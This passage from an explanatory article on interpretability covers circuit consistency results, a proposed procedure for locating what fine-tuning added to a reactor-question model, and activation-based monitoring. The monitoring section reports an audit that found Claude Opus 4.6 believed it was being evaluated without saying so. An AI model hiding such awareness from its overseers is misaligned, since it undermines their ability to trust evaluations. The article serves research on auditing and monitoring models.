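They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons. They used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

| Units and method | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when silencing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
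|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. For example, silencing the circuit for addition harmed another task about as much as silencing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but only a small part of each example's circuit recurred across examples. In a smaller test on one Gemma model, sparse autoencoder latents gave much the same results as neurons.

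Some of the overlap between the larger circuits is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and blocks, 26 of them MLP blocks, so the top 10 percent contains 23 units. With integrated gradients, more than 90 percent of the units in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. If two circuits each consisted of 23 of the 26 MLP blocks, they would share at least 20. Zeroing that many blocks would ruin almost any task, so this result reflects the size of the units as much as how the model organises its work.

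The neuron circuits were also far larger than Lee's list. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, and each example's circuit contains roughly 23,000 to 35,000 of them. If 3.9 percent of the neurons in each example's circuit belong to the task's circuit, and each neuron in the task's circuit appears in at least half of the examples, the task's circuit has between about 900 and 2,700 neurons. Silencing these circuits did more damage than silencing random sets of the same size on most tasks, though silencing the neuron circuit for working out who receives something did not change accuracy on that task.

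In one comparison, the choice of attribution method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. For a single task, the two methods found circuits of heads and blocks that shared only 23 percent of their combined units. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. The circuit a researcher reports for a task may therefore depend heavily on the method used to find it.

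The results don't rule out small, stable circuits for narrow behaviours such as subject–verb agreement. Questions about science or reactors draw on many different facts, so the neurons that matter may vary from one question to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests that a circuit could be redefined as a "fuzzy" set that varies with the input. It also suggests that models may reuse general-purpose parts for many tasks, in which case those parts would be worth studying for themselves.

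Lee could check consistency by finding the most influential coordinates separately for each of the 261 questions and counting how often the same six appear.

### A stronger procedure for an adapted model

The experiments above suggest a better way to look for the mechanism that fine-tuning added. For the reactor model, the search would have six stages.

1. **Define the behaviour and divide the questions.** An engineer writes pairs of questions that differ in one fact and therefore have different answers, such as whether a given pump can inject water at high or at low reactor pressure. The score is the difference in log-probability between the correct and incorrect answers, with the two matched for length and style. Lee sets aside a third of the pairs for selecting units, a third for deciding how many to keep, and a third for the final tests, with no source passage contributing to more than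 one part.
2. **Calculate attribution across all layers.** Lee runs both models on the same text and scores every MLP neuron and attention head in all 26 layers by integrated gradients between the base and adapted activations. Testing units individually would take nearly 180,000 runs per question for the MLP neurons alone, whereas attribution scores all of them together.
3. **Patch between the models.** Lee restores the base activations of ever larger sets of top-ranked units in the adapted model, then inserts their adapted activations in the base model, and compares each result with matched random sets. The smallest set that accounts for a large share of the gain in both directions becomes the candidate circuit.
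4. **Test the paths between units.** Lee changes what one unit sends to one particular later unit, leaves everything else that reads the residual stream unaffected, and measures the effect on the score. If this effect is negligible, the two units may both matter without being connected.
5. **Predict what each unit does.** Before looking at new questions, Lee writes down which ones should activate each unit and which answers should change without it. A role such as "procedural logic" then becomes a prediction that can fail.
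6. **Run the final tests.** On the questions set aside at the start, Lee measures faithfulness, completeness and minimality, then checks consistency between questions and specificity against another subject. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed would show whether the same circuit forms again.

Suppose fine-tuning raised a sender neuron's activation from 3 to 5 and strengthened its connection to a receiver from 0.1 to 0.4. The receiver now gets 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 from the sender. Restoring only the sender's activation lowers this to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and restoring only the connection lowers it to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In this example, the changed connection accounts for more of the difference, which patching the sender's activation cannot show. The number of path tests is manageable when the list is short. Two hundred neurons have at most 19,900 pairs, so testing every pair on 50 questions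 would take about a million short runs. Scoring the connections by attribution first would remove most of those runs.

The whole procedure also needs a test on a model where there is nothing relevant to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, it appeared to find brain activity related to emotional situations. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty, as one would for any statistical estimate.

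For the reactor study, a suitable control would be a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same questions but with the answers shuffled. That copy could learn GPT-4o's brevity and vocabulary, but not which answer belongs to which question. If the procedure also found six "key" units in this copy, and their roles were just as easy to describe, such a list could not be evidence of reactor knowledge.

### Partial lists and monitoring

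Large, well-funded teams have found it hard to produce complete accounts of neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to do so by breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that this proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

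In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern models can be understood without first separating them into learned features. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, found that roughly 90 percent had one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what counts as one job. If it holds up, describing the parts of a circuit will be much easier than the evidence for superposition suggests, though researchers will still have to trace the connections between them.

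Lee could reply that an inspector doesn't need a circuit, because a few units might give a useful warning that a model is about to go wrong without explaining why. Anthropic's recent work gives this reply some support. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods and did not need a circuit. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

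However, a case for monitoring needs its own evidence and must start with the monitor's purpose. Once developers fix a model's weights, the same input gives nearly the same activations. A departure from normal activity therefore means either the input is unusual or someone has changed the model or the software that runs it. To detect altered weights, an inspector can compare a checksum of the file, which is a much stronger check than watching six coordinates because it would detect a change to any weight.

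It would be more useful to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. To test this, Lee would need a large set of answers that engineers had marked correct or incorrect, including kinds of error not used to set the alarm's threshold. The six units would have to predict errors better than six random coordinates, and improve on predictions made from the model's probability for its answer alone, which takes almost no effort to record. The alarm should not go off simply because a valid question differs from the training documents.

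A monitor's false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and the monitor flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 8 percent of its warnings would be real. That might be acceptable if an engineer could check each warning in a minute, but not if each one interrupted an operator during an emergency.
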